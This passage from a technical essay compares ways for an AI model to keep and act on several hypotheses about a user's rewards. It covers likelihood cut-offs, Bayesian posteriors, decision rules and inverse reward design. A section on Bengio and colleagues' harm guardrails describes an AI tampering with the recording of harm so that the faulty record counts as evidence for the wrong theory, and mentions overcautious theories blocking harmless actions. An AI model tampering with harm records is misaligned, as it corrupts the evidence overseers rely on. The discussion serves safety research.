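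log L(r) ≥ log L(r̂) − ζ.

This is exactly a relative-likelihood cut-off at e^(−ζ). The paper sets

ζ = c × log(N/δ),

where c is a constant, δ is the permitted chance of failure and N measures the size of the class. An infinite class has infinitely many rivals, but most of them make nearly identical predictions. N is the number of narrow bands of choice probabilities needed to cover every reward function in the class, so it counts the rivals that differ noticeably. With c = 1, the cut-off is δ/N, which has the same form as the 0.05/m for a finite list.

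If rewards are weighted sums of d features, log N grows roughly as d times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the constants are 1, then ten features, 1,000 comparisons and a 5% chance of failure give a ζ of about 10 × 6.9 + 3, or 72, and a cut-off of about 10⁻³¹. Wilks's theorem would give 10⁻⁴ for the same ten parameters. The first cut-off is much lower because its guarantee holds for any number of comparisons. However, the theorem behind that guarantee doesn't specify the constant, so a developer can't calculate the cut-off from it and has to tune ζ in some other way.

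Zhan and colleagues also prove that the set becomes narrow. With high probability, for every reward it contains, the mean squared error in reward differences, over pairs like those in the data, is at most a constant times

κ² × log(N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of comparisons. The factor κ reflects how little choices say about the size of a strong preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 if rewards range from 0 to 1 but about 150 if they range from 0 to 5. Someone who already picks the better answer 99% of the time will hardly choose differently if they come to care even more.

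These results assume that the true reward is in the class and that the model of human choice is correct. They also bound the error only on pairs like those in the data. The assistant could be nearly certain to have kept the true hypothesis and still not know what the user wants on medical questions if the data contained none. The paper's algorithm looks for the course of action with the best worst-case reward over the set, measured against a reference behaviour because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. This search is computationally hard in general, so the researchers suggest replacing the strict cut-off with a penalty for poor fit.

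Later papers mostly use the set in proofs and something simpler in their experiments. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analyses an algorithm that plans for the least favourable reward in a set of this kind. The method used in its experiments instead trains several reward models, puts their outputs on a common scale and averages them, which removes the disagreement that the set was supposed to preserve.

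*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set to decide which comparisons to ask people for. It judges each hypothesis by the squared distance between its reward differences and those of the best fit, rather than by its likelihood. The practical version again substitutes a few reward models, each trained on a different resample of the feedback. These models keep some of the disagreement, but the theorem doesn't establish how often such a small group will include something close to the truth. In another variant, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trim hypotheses by posterior probability, which also depends on how plausible each one was beforehand.

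### Measured coverage in classifiers

Löhr and colleagues (2025) measured the coverage of relative-likelihood sets for neural-network classifiers. The truth is much easier to check for classifiers than for reward models. For each test item, the researchers had labels from many people and treated the proportion who chose each label as the true distribution. A reward learner usually has one choice from one person and no independent record of the reward behind it.

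They used three datasets. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences, and 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The CIFAR-10 test images show animals and vehicles in ten categories, with about 51 labels per image. QualityMRI contains 310 medical scans that radiologists rated for image quality. The networks trained on single labels drawn from these human judgments or, for CIFAR-10, on its ordinary training labels.

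Each group had 20 networks. One approximated the best fit, and the others stopped training at evenly spaced values of γ between α and 1. The strong starting biases came from adding 100 to the internal score of one class in each network, so before training, one network assigned nearly all probability to "cat" for every image and another to "ship". For each test item, the group's lowest and highest probabilities for a class define that class's interval, and the credal set contains every distribution that stays within all the intervals.

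The set covers an item if it contains the distribution of human labels. The table gives the coverage, followed by the average interval width.

| α | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10 | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, width 0.24 | 50%, width 0.05 | 50%, width 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 41%, width 0.37 | 58%, width 0.11 | 61%, width 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 71%, width 0.64 | 68%, width 0.18 | 75%, width 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 85%, width 0.69 | 75%, width 0.23 | 80%, width 0.74 |

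Lowering α raised coverage on all three datasets, but none of these nonzero settings reached 95%. At α = 0, coverage was 100% and the width was 1, so the sets were uninformative. Coverage at the same α also differed between datasets, so a developer couldn't state a coverage level from α alone. On CIFAR-10, where the networks classify well, 75% coverage needed an average width of only 0.23, while similar coverage on QualityMRI needed intervals about three times as wide.

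An ordinary group of separately trained networks had 45% coverage on ChaosNLI with a width of 0.39. The relative-likelihood method has close to the same coverage at a similar width, so its main benefit there is that users can choose higher coverage. The other methods compared mostly stayed at low coverage.

Besides the cut-off, these figures depend on the starting bias and on how the researchers turned a group of networks into a set. A starting bias below 100 gave lower coverage because the networks ended up more alike. On CIFAR-10, ordinary groups had 45% coverage when the researchers used an interval for each class, but 0% when they allowed only mixtures of the networks' predictions. The intervals include combinations of probabilities that no mixture produces.

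The α in these experiments is probably not comparable with the cut-offs from Wilks's theorem, because it seems to apply to a likelihood ratio averaged over examples, not to the ratio for the whole dataset. At α = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, the least accurate network in the set classified 49% of the test images correctly, compared with about 94% for the best fit. An overall ratio of 5 to 1 over 50,000 training labels would allow only a tiny difference in fit. If the average ratio per label is 0.2, the ratio for the whole dataset is 0.2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. Coverage was only 75% even with sets wide enough to include the 49% network.

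### Why higher coverage made detection worse

Löhr and colleagues also tested whether the sets could be used to detect images unlike the training data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, then showed them familiar kinds of images and photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. A useful measure of uncertainty should be higher for the house numbers. They scored each measure by the chance that it is higher for a random unfamiliar image than for a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

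| α | Coverage on CIFAR-10 | Detection of SVHN images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.948 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 0.906 |
| 0.4 | 68% | 0.739 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.582 |

Detection got worse as coverage improved, and it also got worse on the four other unfamiliar datasets they tried as α dropped from 1 to 0.2. They attribute this to a low α admitting poorly fitting networks, which disagree about familiar images too. Detection depends on uncertainty being higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, and that gap shrinks when uncertainty about the familiar ones rises.

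The assistant's six hypotheses have the same problem. The table shows how much their predictions differ on everyday questions, which have feedback, and on medical questions, which have none.

| Hypotheses kept | Width on everyday questions | Width on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit (the 0.7 hypothesis and its twin) | 0 | 0.6 |
| α = 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Keep all | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the assistant keeps only the two best-fitting hypotheses, any disagreement between them is a sign that the question is unfamiliar. Keeping all six makes it equally unsure about trains and chest pain, so its uncertainty no longer shows which question is unfamiliar. A narrow set can therefore be better for noticing a new kind of question, but a wide set is more likely to contain the true reward.

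The measure of uncertainty might also have caused part of the decline. Löhr and colleagues used the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), González-García, Chau and colleagues argue that this difference has no clear meaning and propose using the largest distance between two distributions in the set instead.

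González-García and colleagues compared the measures by discarding the most uncertain predictions first and recording the accuracy on the rest. Averaged over 59 datasets with up to ten classes, the distance measure scored 86.8 out of 100 and the entropy difference scored 79.5. But these results don't establish that the distance measure would fix detection at a low α. They warn that their measures may be more sensitive to a single badly calibrated network, and using a low α means deliberately adding such networks.

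### One network instead of twenty

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, the 2026 follow-up, avoids retraining by adjusting the scores of a single trained classifier. It adds the same number t to one class's score on every training example, so raising t makes that class more probable. It raises t from zero until the likelihood of the training data falls to α times its original value, then lowers t from zero until the same happens. Applying these two limits to a new input gives the highest and lowest plausible probabilities for that class. The log-likelihood has a single peak as t varies, so a simple numerical search finds both limits. The method shifts one class at a time because finding the lowest probability under joint shifts is much harder.

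On CIFAR-10, the method gave a better trade-off between coverage and width than the 20-network version at high coverage, and a similar one at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI, the two performed about equally well at high coverage. The method was slightly worse at detection than groups of networks. The researchers also applied it to large pretrained models, including CLIP, which matches images with text.

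The savings come from considering far fewer alternatives. If the assistant's best fit gives the user a 0.7 chance of picking the brief answer on every question, a cut-off of 1/8 lets the method shift that chance to anywhere between 0.38 and 0.92. But the same shift applies to every question, so medical questions have the same range. The twin fits the record equally well, but its chance for medical questions is 0.1, which is outside that range.

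## Why not simply use a Bayesian posterior?

A likelihood cut-off ignores how plausible each reward hypothesis was before the feedback arrived. A Bayesian system accounts for this by starting with a prior, which gives every hypothesis a probability. It multiplies each prior probability by the hypothesis's likelihood, then divides each product by their sum to get the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the feedback.

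If the assistant gives its five original hypotheses equal prior probabilities of 0.2, the user's ten choices lead to this posterior.

| Chance of picking brief | γ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.215 | 0.127 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.592 |
| 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.260 |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |

With equal priors, the posterior is γ divided by the sum of the γ values, so it ranks the hypotheses in the same order. But the assistant can add and average posterior probabilities, which it can't do with γ. It can conclude that there is a 72% probability that the user prefers brevity, and about a 67% probability that the next choice will be "brief". It also doesn't need a cut-off, because an unlikely hypothesis stays on the list with little weight.

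### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this idea to demonstrations. In its example, a person keeps returning to a place and taking the same action there. The action leads back to that place 40% of the time and to each of two other places 30% of the time. The person may value any of the three places, so the system needs a probability for each explanation.

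Their likelihood resembles the model of noisy choice used for comparisons. The probability that the person takes action a in situation s is proportional to

e^(β × Q\*(s, a)),

where Q\*(s, a) is the total future reward from taking a and then acting as well as possible. The probabilities of all the actions have to add up to 1, so the formula needs a divisor that depends on the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir treat the divisor as a constant when they sample from the posterior, but later versions of the method include it.

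*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests different priors for different problems. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some limits as equally likely, while a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits tasks where most situations hardly matter. For simulated adventure games, the paper uses a prior under which similar situations tend to have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether a door is locked. This prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the generic priors. The paper also proves that the algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, if the demonstrator is optimal and the system knows their whole policy. So a method that returns a single reward function can still depend on an unstated prior.

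To minimise its expected loss under the posterior, a system only has to plan for the average reward function. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the situations it leads to, so averaging the rewards first gives the same result as averaging the policy's value over all the reward functions. In the assistant's case, the average reward for answering an everyday question briefly is about 0.76 higher than for answering it thoroughly, so it should answer briefly.

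The main difficulty is computation. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler moves through the possible reward functions in small steps and accepts or rejects each step according to the ratio of the proposed reward function's posterior probability to the current one's. This avoids adding up the probabilities of all reward functions, but the sampler must still compute the best policy for each one it tries. In random environments with 10 to 1,000 situations, the method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than the older algorithm, even though it assumed a uniform prior and the true rewards came from a normal distribution.

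Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) report in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that this kind of method would take more than ten hours to draw a single sample for an Atari game. They avoid the planning step by using comparisons between recorded games, which they score with the Bradley–Terry model. They first train a neural network to describe each moment of a game by 64 features, then freeze it and treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Each recorded game goes through the network only once, and scoring a new set of weights then takes a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes.

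They then trained some game-playing agents on the average of the sampled rewards and others on the most probable one. The table compares the agents' scores with those of an earlier method that keeps only a maximum-likelihood reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | Maximum likelihood | Posterior average | Posterior peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
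| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

The posterior average did better than maximum likelihood in three of the five games. But the new method also trained its features differently, which improved its results, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Bayesian part. The posterior's average and peak, in the last two columns, are easier to compare because they come from the same posterior. The peak, which is the most probable reward function, did slightly better than the average in two games but much worse in Enduro, so it can be a poor summary of the rest of the posterior.

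The posterior also revealed a problem that a single reward function would have hidden. An agent that does nothing in Beam Rider scores zero, but its game lasts almost 100,000 steps, and the learned reward functions tended to give a small reward for each step. The idle agent's total learned reward averaged 102.5, well above the 57.6 for the best of the properly trained agents in the comparison. But 5% of the sampled reward functions put the idle agent's total at −1,557 or lower, which would lead a risk-averse system to reject it.

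These samples differ only in the 64 weights. If the frozen network ignores something the person cares about, none of the sampled reward functions includes it, and the posterior will look more certain than it should. Approximation is still normal practice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the posterior can be calculated exactly only in a few special cases, and uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

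### Summing and maximising

With five hypotheses, γ and the posterior give similar results, but they can differ greatly when many hypotheses are versions of the same view of the user.

Suppose one hypothesis has a γ of 1, and a rival view has a thousand variants with a γ of 0.01 each. If all 1,001 hypotheses have equal priors, the rival view's share of the posterior is

(1,000 × 0.01) / (1 + 1,000 × 0.01) = 10/11, or about 91%.

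Relative likelihood gives the rival view only 0.01, because it takes the highest γ among the variants instead of their sum.

The feedback counts against the rival view in both calculations. Equal priors gave that view odds of 1,000 to 1 before any feedback, and the feedback cut them to 10 to 1. The 91% therefore comes mostly from the prior. It is reasonable if the variants are a thousand distinct kinds of user, each as common as the first kind. But if they are near-copies that a programmer happened to list separately, it makes more sense to give each view half the prior and divide the rival's half among its variants, which leaves the rival view with about 1%.

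The assistant's own list has this problem on a small scale. Adding the twin of the 0.7 hypothesis and giving all six hypotheses equal priors raises the probability that the user prefers brevity on everyday questions from 72% to 82%, even though the user has made no further choices. Splitting the 0.7 hypothesis's prior between the twins would keep that probability at 72%.

If we score a view by the highest likelihood among its variants, adding copies of a variant doesn't change the score. But this favours views with many different variants, because one of them will often fit well by luck. Averaging the likelihoods instead penalises a view for the variants that fit badly, but the average needs weights, and these are a prior over the variants.

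There is also no neutral prior for a continuous quantity. If the user had picked the brief answer ten times out of ten, a uniform prior over the user's chance of picking "brief" would put the probability of another brief choice at 0.92. A uniform prior over the difference in reward, from −5 to 5, would put it at 0.96, and widening the range to ±50 would raise it to 0.998. With no limits on the range, there would be no posterior, because the total used to normalize it would be infinite. Ramachandran and Amir offer an unlimited flat prior as an option for rewards in general. A relative-likelihood cut-off of 1/8 keeps only the hypotheses in which the chance of picking "brief" is above about 0.81, whichever scale the developer uses.

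### What a prior can settle

The twins also show why a system may need a prior. They give every choice so far the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. If this user asks a medical question, the brief answer is better by 0.85 under the 0.7 hypothesis and worse by 2.2 under its twin. Considering only these two hypotheses, the brief answer has the higher average reward if the twin has less than about 28% of their combined probability. A cut-off on likelihood can't determine the twin's share, because both hypotheses have the same likelihood.

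Records of other users might give the assistant a well-supported prior. For example, they might show that one in ten people who like short answers about trains want long ones about medicine. Suppose the assistant instead gives equal priors to the hypotheses that this user wants short or long answers about medicine, only because it can't tell them apart. It will then report a probability of 50% that looks just as precise but rests on no evidence. A set containing both hypotheses would represent the assistant's knowledge more accurately, but the assistant would still need a way to choose which answer to send.

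### The dispute over likelihoodism

Likelihoodists think statisticians should measure evidence by likelihoods alone. Their best argument is that people with different priors can agree on this measure. One engineer may believe that most users like brevity and another that most don't care, but both can calculate that the ten choices are 2.3 times as probable under the 0.7 hypothesis as under the no-preference hypothesis. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) reports a common likelihoodist position, defended by the philosopher Elliott Sober, that people should use a prior if it has good empirical support and otherwise say only what the evidence supports, not what to believe. A scientist can sometimes leave the question of belief open, but an assistant has to send some answer.

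In *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014), Gandenberger proposed minimal requirements for a rule about which hypotheses to commit to, and proved that no rule based purely on likelihoods meets them. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016), he argued that there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or actions without priors. For example, he argued against the principle that anyone whose evidence favours A over B by at least some fixed ratio should believe A over B.

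Tokhadze presents a version of his counterexample in which a machine selects tickets from a set of ten. The machine either decides on each ticket at random, with a 50% chance of selecting it, or selects the same tickets every time. In the first round it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. This result has a probability of 1/1,024 under the random hypothesis and 1 under the hypothesis that the machine always selects these four, so the evidence favours the fixed selection by 1,024 to 1. But as with Barnard's rival, whatever the machine selected, the evidence would have favoured some fixed selection by the same ratio, so the first round is no reason to think that the selection is fixed. Requiring a higher ratio doesn't solve the problem, because adding more tickets can raise the ratio above any threshold.

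A Bayesian can handle this case easily. Suppose the random hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%, and the 1,024 fixed selections share the other 50% equally. The first round rules out all but one of the fixed selections, and the remaining one has a posterior probability of 50%, the same as all the fixed selections had together before the round. If the machine selects the same four tickets again, the probability that the selection is fixed rises to 99.9%.

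Tokhadze replies that the threshold can vary from one pair of hypotheses to another. In the ticket example, a threshold between 1,024 and about a million would suspend judgement after the first round and accept the fixed selection if the second round matched. To find the right threshold, he uses the ratio form of Bayes' rule:

posterior of A / posterior of B = (likelihood of A / likelihood of B) × (prior of A / prior of B).

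To judge whether A is more probable than B, we therefore need only the ratio of their priors, not the absolute probability of either. Tokhadze thinks scientists can often estimate this ratio from simplicity, past predictive success and the like. He admits that they sometimes can't, for example when judging whether a god or a multitude of universes better explains why the constants of physics permit life.

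This reply works for a single comparison and helps when there may be unlisted hypotheses. But it defends likelihoodism by reintroducing part of the prior. Four such ratios would determine the whole prior over the assistant's five hypotheses. The reply therefore doesn't seem to refute Gandenberger's main claim that likelihoods alone can't guide belief.

Branden Fitelson (2007) raised a different objection, about evidence itself. Suppose someone draws a card and tells us that it is a spade. The ace of spades is certain to be a spade, while a black card has only a 50% chance of being one. By the law of likelihood, learning that the card is a spade therefore favours "ace of spades" over "black". Yet it also proves that the card is black and leaves the ace as only one of thirteen possibilities.

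The usual reply is that the law of likelihood applies only to competing hypotheses, and "black" and "ace of spades" don't compete because the ace of spades is a black card. Chandler (2013), in *Contrastive confirmation*, compared four probabilistic accounts of when evidence favours one hypothesis over another and still preferred the law of likelihood. The objection matters little for a list of reward hypotheses that exclude one another. Grading by γ also avoids the problem. If the hypotheses are the 52 cards, "black" and "ace of spades" both have a plausibility of 1. But the degree of belief, which is 1 minus the plausibility of the denial, is 1 for "black" and 0 for "ace of spades".

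### Trimming the posterior

A system can also use a prior without averaging over the whole posterior. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worry that the average can hide a danger. They imagine a committee of experts who disagree about whether an action is harmful, only one of whom has the right theory. If that expert is in the minority, the committee can vote to approve a harmful action. Following the most worried member would be safe, but that member's theory may be much less plausible than the others.

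The method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a share α of the total for all theories ranked at or above it, including itself. The shares for the assistant's five hypotheses are as follows.

| Chance of picking brief | Posterior | Total at or above this rank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.853 | 0.31 |
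| 0.9 | 0.127 | 0.980 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.00002 |

Setting α to 1 keeps only the most probable hypothesis, and lowering it keeps more. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in the set at all times. With equal priors of 0.2 and a 5% risk of losing the true hypothesis, α has to be below 0.01. After the ten choices, this keeps every hypothesis except the 0.1 hypothesis.

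The proof follows the inverse of the truth's posterior, which rises when the feedback is misleading. Let w be the truth's current posterior and p(z) the probability it gives to the next piece of feedback, z. Let wⱼ and pⱼ(z) be the same quantities for theory j, where the list includes the truth. After the system sees z, the inverse becomes

[sum over j of wⱼ × pⱼ(z)] / [w × p(z)].

To find the expected value of the inverse, we multiply by p(z) and add up over every z that is possible under the true theory. The p(z) cancels, leaving at most 1/w, because each theory's probabilities for z add up to at most 1. So the inverse never rises on average, whatever the earlier feedback was, which makes it a supermartingale.

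Ville's inequality (1939) implies that a non-negative process of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. With k = 1/δ, the probability that the truth's posterior ever falls to δ times its prior or lower is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, and its share of the total in the rule is at least α too, because that total is never more than 1.

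The theorem covers a system that checks its hypotheses after every choice, unlike guarantees for a single check of the full record. It also doesn't require the pieces of feedback to be independent, so the assistant may use earlier answers to choose its next question. The bound on the posterior isn't needlessly loose. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives the first observation a 5% chance, while a rival theory has a prior of 99% and gives it a 100% chance. The two theories make the same predictions about everything afterwards. If the first observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.05% and stays there.

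However, this guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list and the developer to know a lower limit for its prior. With equal priors on a million hypotheses and a 5% risk of failure, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is about the same as the likelihood cut-off for a million rivals, because both guarantees must allow for the number of ways the AI could be misled.

Once the set contains the true theory, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least as high as the true probability. A guardrail can then block every action for which this maximum is too high. The paper also has a simpler version for independent observations, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. With enough data, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does, provided no two theories are likelihood-equivalent. Suppose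 the true theory's posterior stays at 0.1 and it predicts harm with probability 0.9, while a likelihood-equivalent theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.2. The products are 0.09 and 0.18, so the guardrail uses the second theory and underestimates the danger however much data it collects. The set avoids this problem if α is low enough.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated bandit game with ten possible actions, or arms. Each arm has ten visible features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The agent starts with equal priors on all 1,024 possible lists. The rewards are noisy. An episode lasts up to 25 steps. The agent seeks reward, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends early. A guardrail blocks an arm when it estimates that the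 chance of an explosion is above a chosen limit, and the episode also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm.

Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that averages the chance of an explosion over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. Results also depended on the limit. Even a guardrail that uses the true probability of an explosion can allow many explosions if the limit is a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk would end in an explosion about 93% of the time.

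The theorem is little help in choosing α here. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and limiting the risk of failure to 5% requires an α below 0.00005. The moderate values that worked about as well as averaging have no guarantee. In a separate test without a guardrail, the highest estimate in the set was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The good overall record came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

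The test also favours averaging because the agent's prior matches the way the researchers drew the hidden lists. An AI inferring human values won't have a prior known to be right. Bengio and colleagues list other problems, including how to compute the posterior, search it quickly for a cautious theory, and stop simple but overcautious theories from blocking harmless actions.

They also discuss two theories that feedback can't separate in time. One says the system receives a report of harm whenever harm occurs, and the other says it receives one whenever somebody records harm. While the recording works, both theories give the feedback the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. They make different predictions only if the recording fails, for instance because the AI has tampered with it, and the faulty record then counts as evidence for the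 wrong theory. With a low enough α, the set very probably contains both theories until then. If the true theory classes tampering as harmful, a guardrail that checks every theory in the set could block the first attempt.

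## How should an AI act on the hypotheses it keeps, and when should it ask?

A set of reward hypotheses often doesn't settle what to do, because the hypotheses can favour different actions. Suppose the assistant's user asks an eleventh everyday question. The assistant can answer briefly, answer thoroughly, or ask which kind of answer the user wants and then give it. Let a thorough answer be worth 0 under every hypothesis. A brief answer is then worth the difference in reward between the two styles, which is the log-odds of the user picking "brief". Under the hypothesis that the user picks "brief" with probability 0.7, that is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Asking takes up the user's time, which subtracts 0.2 from the value of the answer that follows.

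| Chance of picking brief | Answer briefly | Answer thoroughly | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

Asking has a regret of 0.2 whichever hypothesis is true. A brief answer has no regret under the top three hypotheses, but 0.85 under the 0.3 hypothesis and 2.20 under the 0.1 hypothesis.

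### Four decision rules

An assistant with a posterior can pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the action's average value over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Minimising expected regret leads to the same choice. An assistant that has a set of hypotheses without probabilities can't take this average, so it has to compare actions by their worst cases. Maximin, the rule behind Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's pessimistic policy, picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Minimax regret, which Rob-ReL applies to its estimates, picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

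Cattaneo (2005), in *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, proposed a rule for graded sets. The AI picks the action that minimises

max over h of γ(h) × L(h, action),

where L is the loss from the action if h is true. A hypothesis can therefore influence the choice by being plausible or by predicting a large loss. The table applies these rules to the eleventh question, with regret as the loss and equal priors for the expected regret.

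| Rule | Brief | Thorough | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret under the best fit | 0 | 0.85 | 0.20 | brief |
| Largest regret, α = 1/8 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.20 | brief |
| Largest regret, α = 1/32 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.20 | ask |
| Largest regret, all five | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.20 | ask |
| Likelihood-weighted regret | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.20 | brief |
| Expected regret | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | brief |

With minimax regret over all five hypotheses, the assistant would ask even if the penalty for asking were 2.19, because of a hypothesis with a γ of 0.00003. With the weighted rule, it asks only if the penalty is below about 0.03.

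In *Likelihood decision functions*, Cattaneo (2013) generalises the rule by raising γ to a power k. As k approaches 0, all hypotheses with a positive likelihood count equally, which gives plain minimax. As k grows, the rule approaches choosing by the best fit alone. Varying k covers the same range of rules as varying the cut-off α, but never excludes a hypothesis. Cattaneo doesn't count plain minimax as a likelihood-based rule, because the evidence has no effect on it.

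### How the stakes set the cut-off

Now suppose the user asks how to rewire a lamp. If the 0.3 hypothesis is true, this user relies on details that a brief answer leaves out, so a brief answer causes a loss of 100. Everything else stays the same.

The likelihood-weighted loss of a brief answer rises to 0.034 × 100, or about 3.4, and its expected loss rises to about 2. The loss from asking is still 0.2, so asking is now better under both rules. With a cut-off of 1/8, however, the assistant has already dropped the 0.3 hypothesis, so it still answers briefly and would do so even if the possible loss were a million.

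Cattaneo's 2013 paper gives the general relationship. Suppose wrongly rejecting a hypothesis costs c₁ and wrongly keeping it costs c₂, where c₁ is larger. With k = 1, the weighted rule rejects the hypothesis if

γ < c₂ / c₁.

The everyday question and the lamp question need different cut-offs. For the everyday question, ignoring the 0.3 hypothesis could lose 0.85 and guarding against it loses 0.2, so the cut-off is 0.2/0.85, or 0.24. For the lamp, it is 0.2/100, or 0.002. The hypothesis has a γ of 0.034, so the assistant can ignore it for the everyday question but not for the lamp.

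This problem remains even with good coverage. With one adjustable parameter, a cut-off of 1/8 excludes the true hypothesis for about 4% of users. That rate may be fine for recipes, but it is too high for a decision in which one mistake is 500 times as bad as asking a question.

A cut-off of 1/32 keeps the 0.3 hypothesis, so the assistant asks about the lamp. But if the user had picked the brief answer once more, γ would have fallen to 0.014, below the cut-off, and the assistant would have answered briefly despite the possible loss of 100. If it had used the weighted loss instead, it would still have asked, because that loss would have fallen only from 3.4 to 1.4.

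The weighted rule also works better with flexible models than the low relative likelihoods of true rewards might suggest. If the assistant learns separate preferences for ten subjects, the true hypothesis may have a γ of only 0.006. But an answer about recipes depends only on the recipe preference. As Cattaneo noted in 2005, the rule then weights each recipe preference by the highest γ of any hypothesis that includes it, which is the hypothesis whose other nine preferences best fit the data. If the true recipe preference has a γ of 0.6 on the recipe data, its weight in the decision is 0.6.

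However, the rule takes a maximum, so it doesn't add up separate dangers. Suppose ten hypotheses each have a γ of 0.01 and predict a loss of 10 from acting, while the best-fitting hypothesis predicts none. The weighted loss is only 0.1, so if asking carries a loss of 0.2, an AI would act without asking, even though the expected loss from acting is about 0.9 with equal priors.

### Worst cases depend on the baseline

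The table of rules left out maximin. Over all five hypotheses, the lowest value is −2.20 for the brief answer, −0.20 for asking and 0 for the thorough answer, so maximin picks the thorough answer, even though this user seems to prefer brevity. The thorough answer wins only because we set its value to 0 under every hypothesis. If we set the brief answer to 0 instead, the thorough answer's lowest value is −2.20 and maximin picks the brief answer.

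Both versions describe the same preferences, since they differ only by a constant under each hypothesis. But these constants can change which hypothesis is the worst case, so researchers' conventions for setting them are no longer harmless when an AI plans for the worst case.

Regret avoids the problem because it compares each action with the best one under the same hypothesis, so any added constant cancels. Cattaneo's weighted rule needs the same safeguard, because an added constant can change the result. If we added 10 to every loss in the lamp example, the weighted loss would be 10 for the brief answer, from the 0.7 hypothesis, and 10.2 for asking, so the assistant would go back to answering briefly. Cattaneo treats losses as relative quantities with a meaningful zero, and recommends regret when only utilities are available.

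### Inverse reward design

Developers can also build the baseline into a robot's planning. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied feedback that is itself a reward function. In their example, a designer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She thinks only of grass and dirt paths and forgets that the robot might come across lava. A robot that takes her function literally may drive straight through the lava.

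The method treats the written reward function, or proxy, as evidence about the one Alice intends. It assumes that the probability of her writing a given proxy is proportional to

e^(β × the true reward earned, on average, by following the proxy in the training environment).

The training environment has no lava, so an intended reward that heavily penalises lava gives Alice's proxy the same probability as one that ignores lava. These two rewards are likelihood-equivalent, like the 0.7 hypothesis and its twin. The robot can therefore infer that the proxy contains no information about lava. It samples reward functions from the posterior and plans a route that scores well even under the sampled function that rates it lowest.

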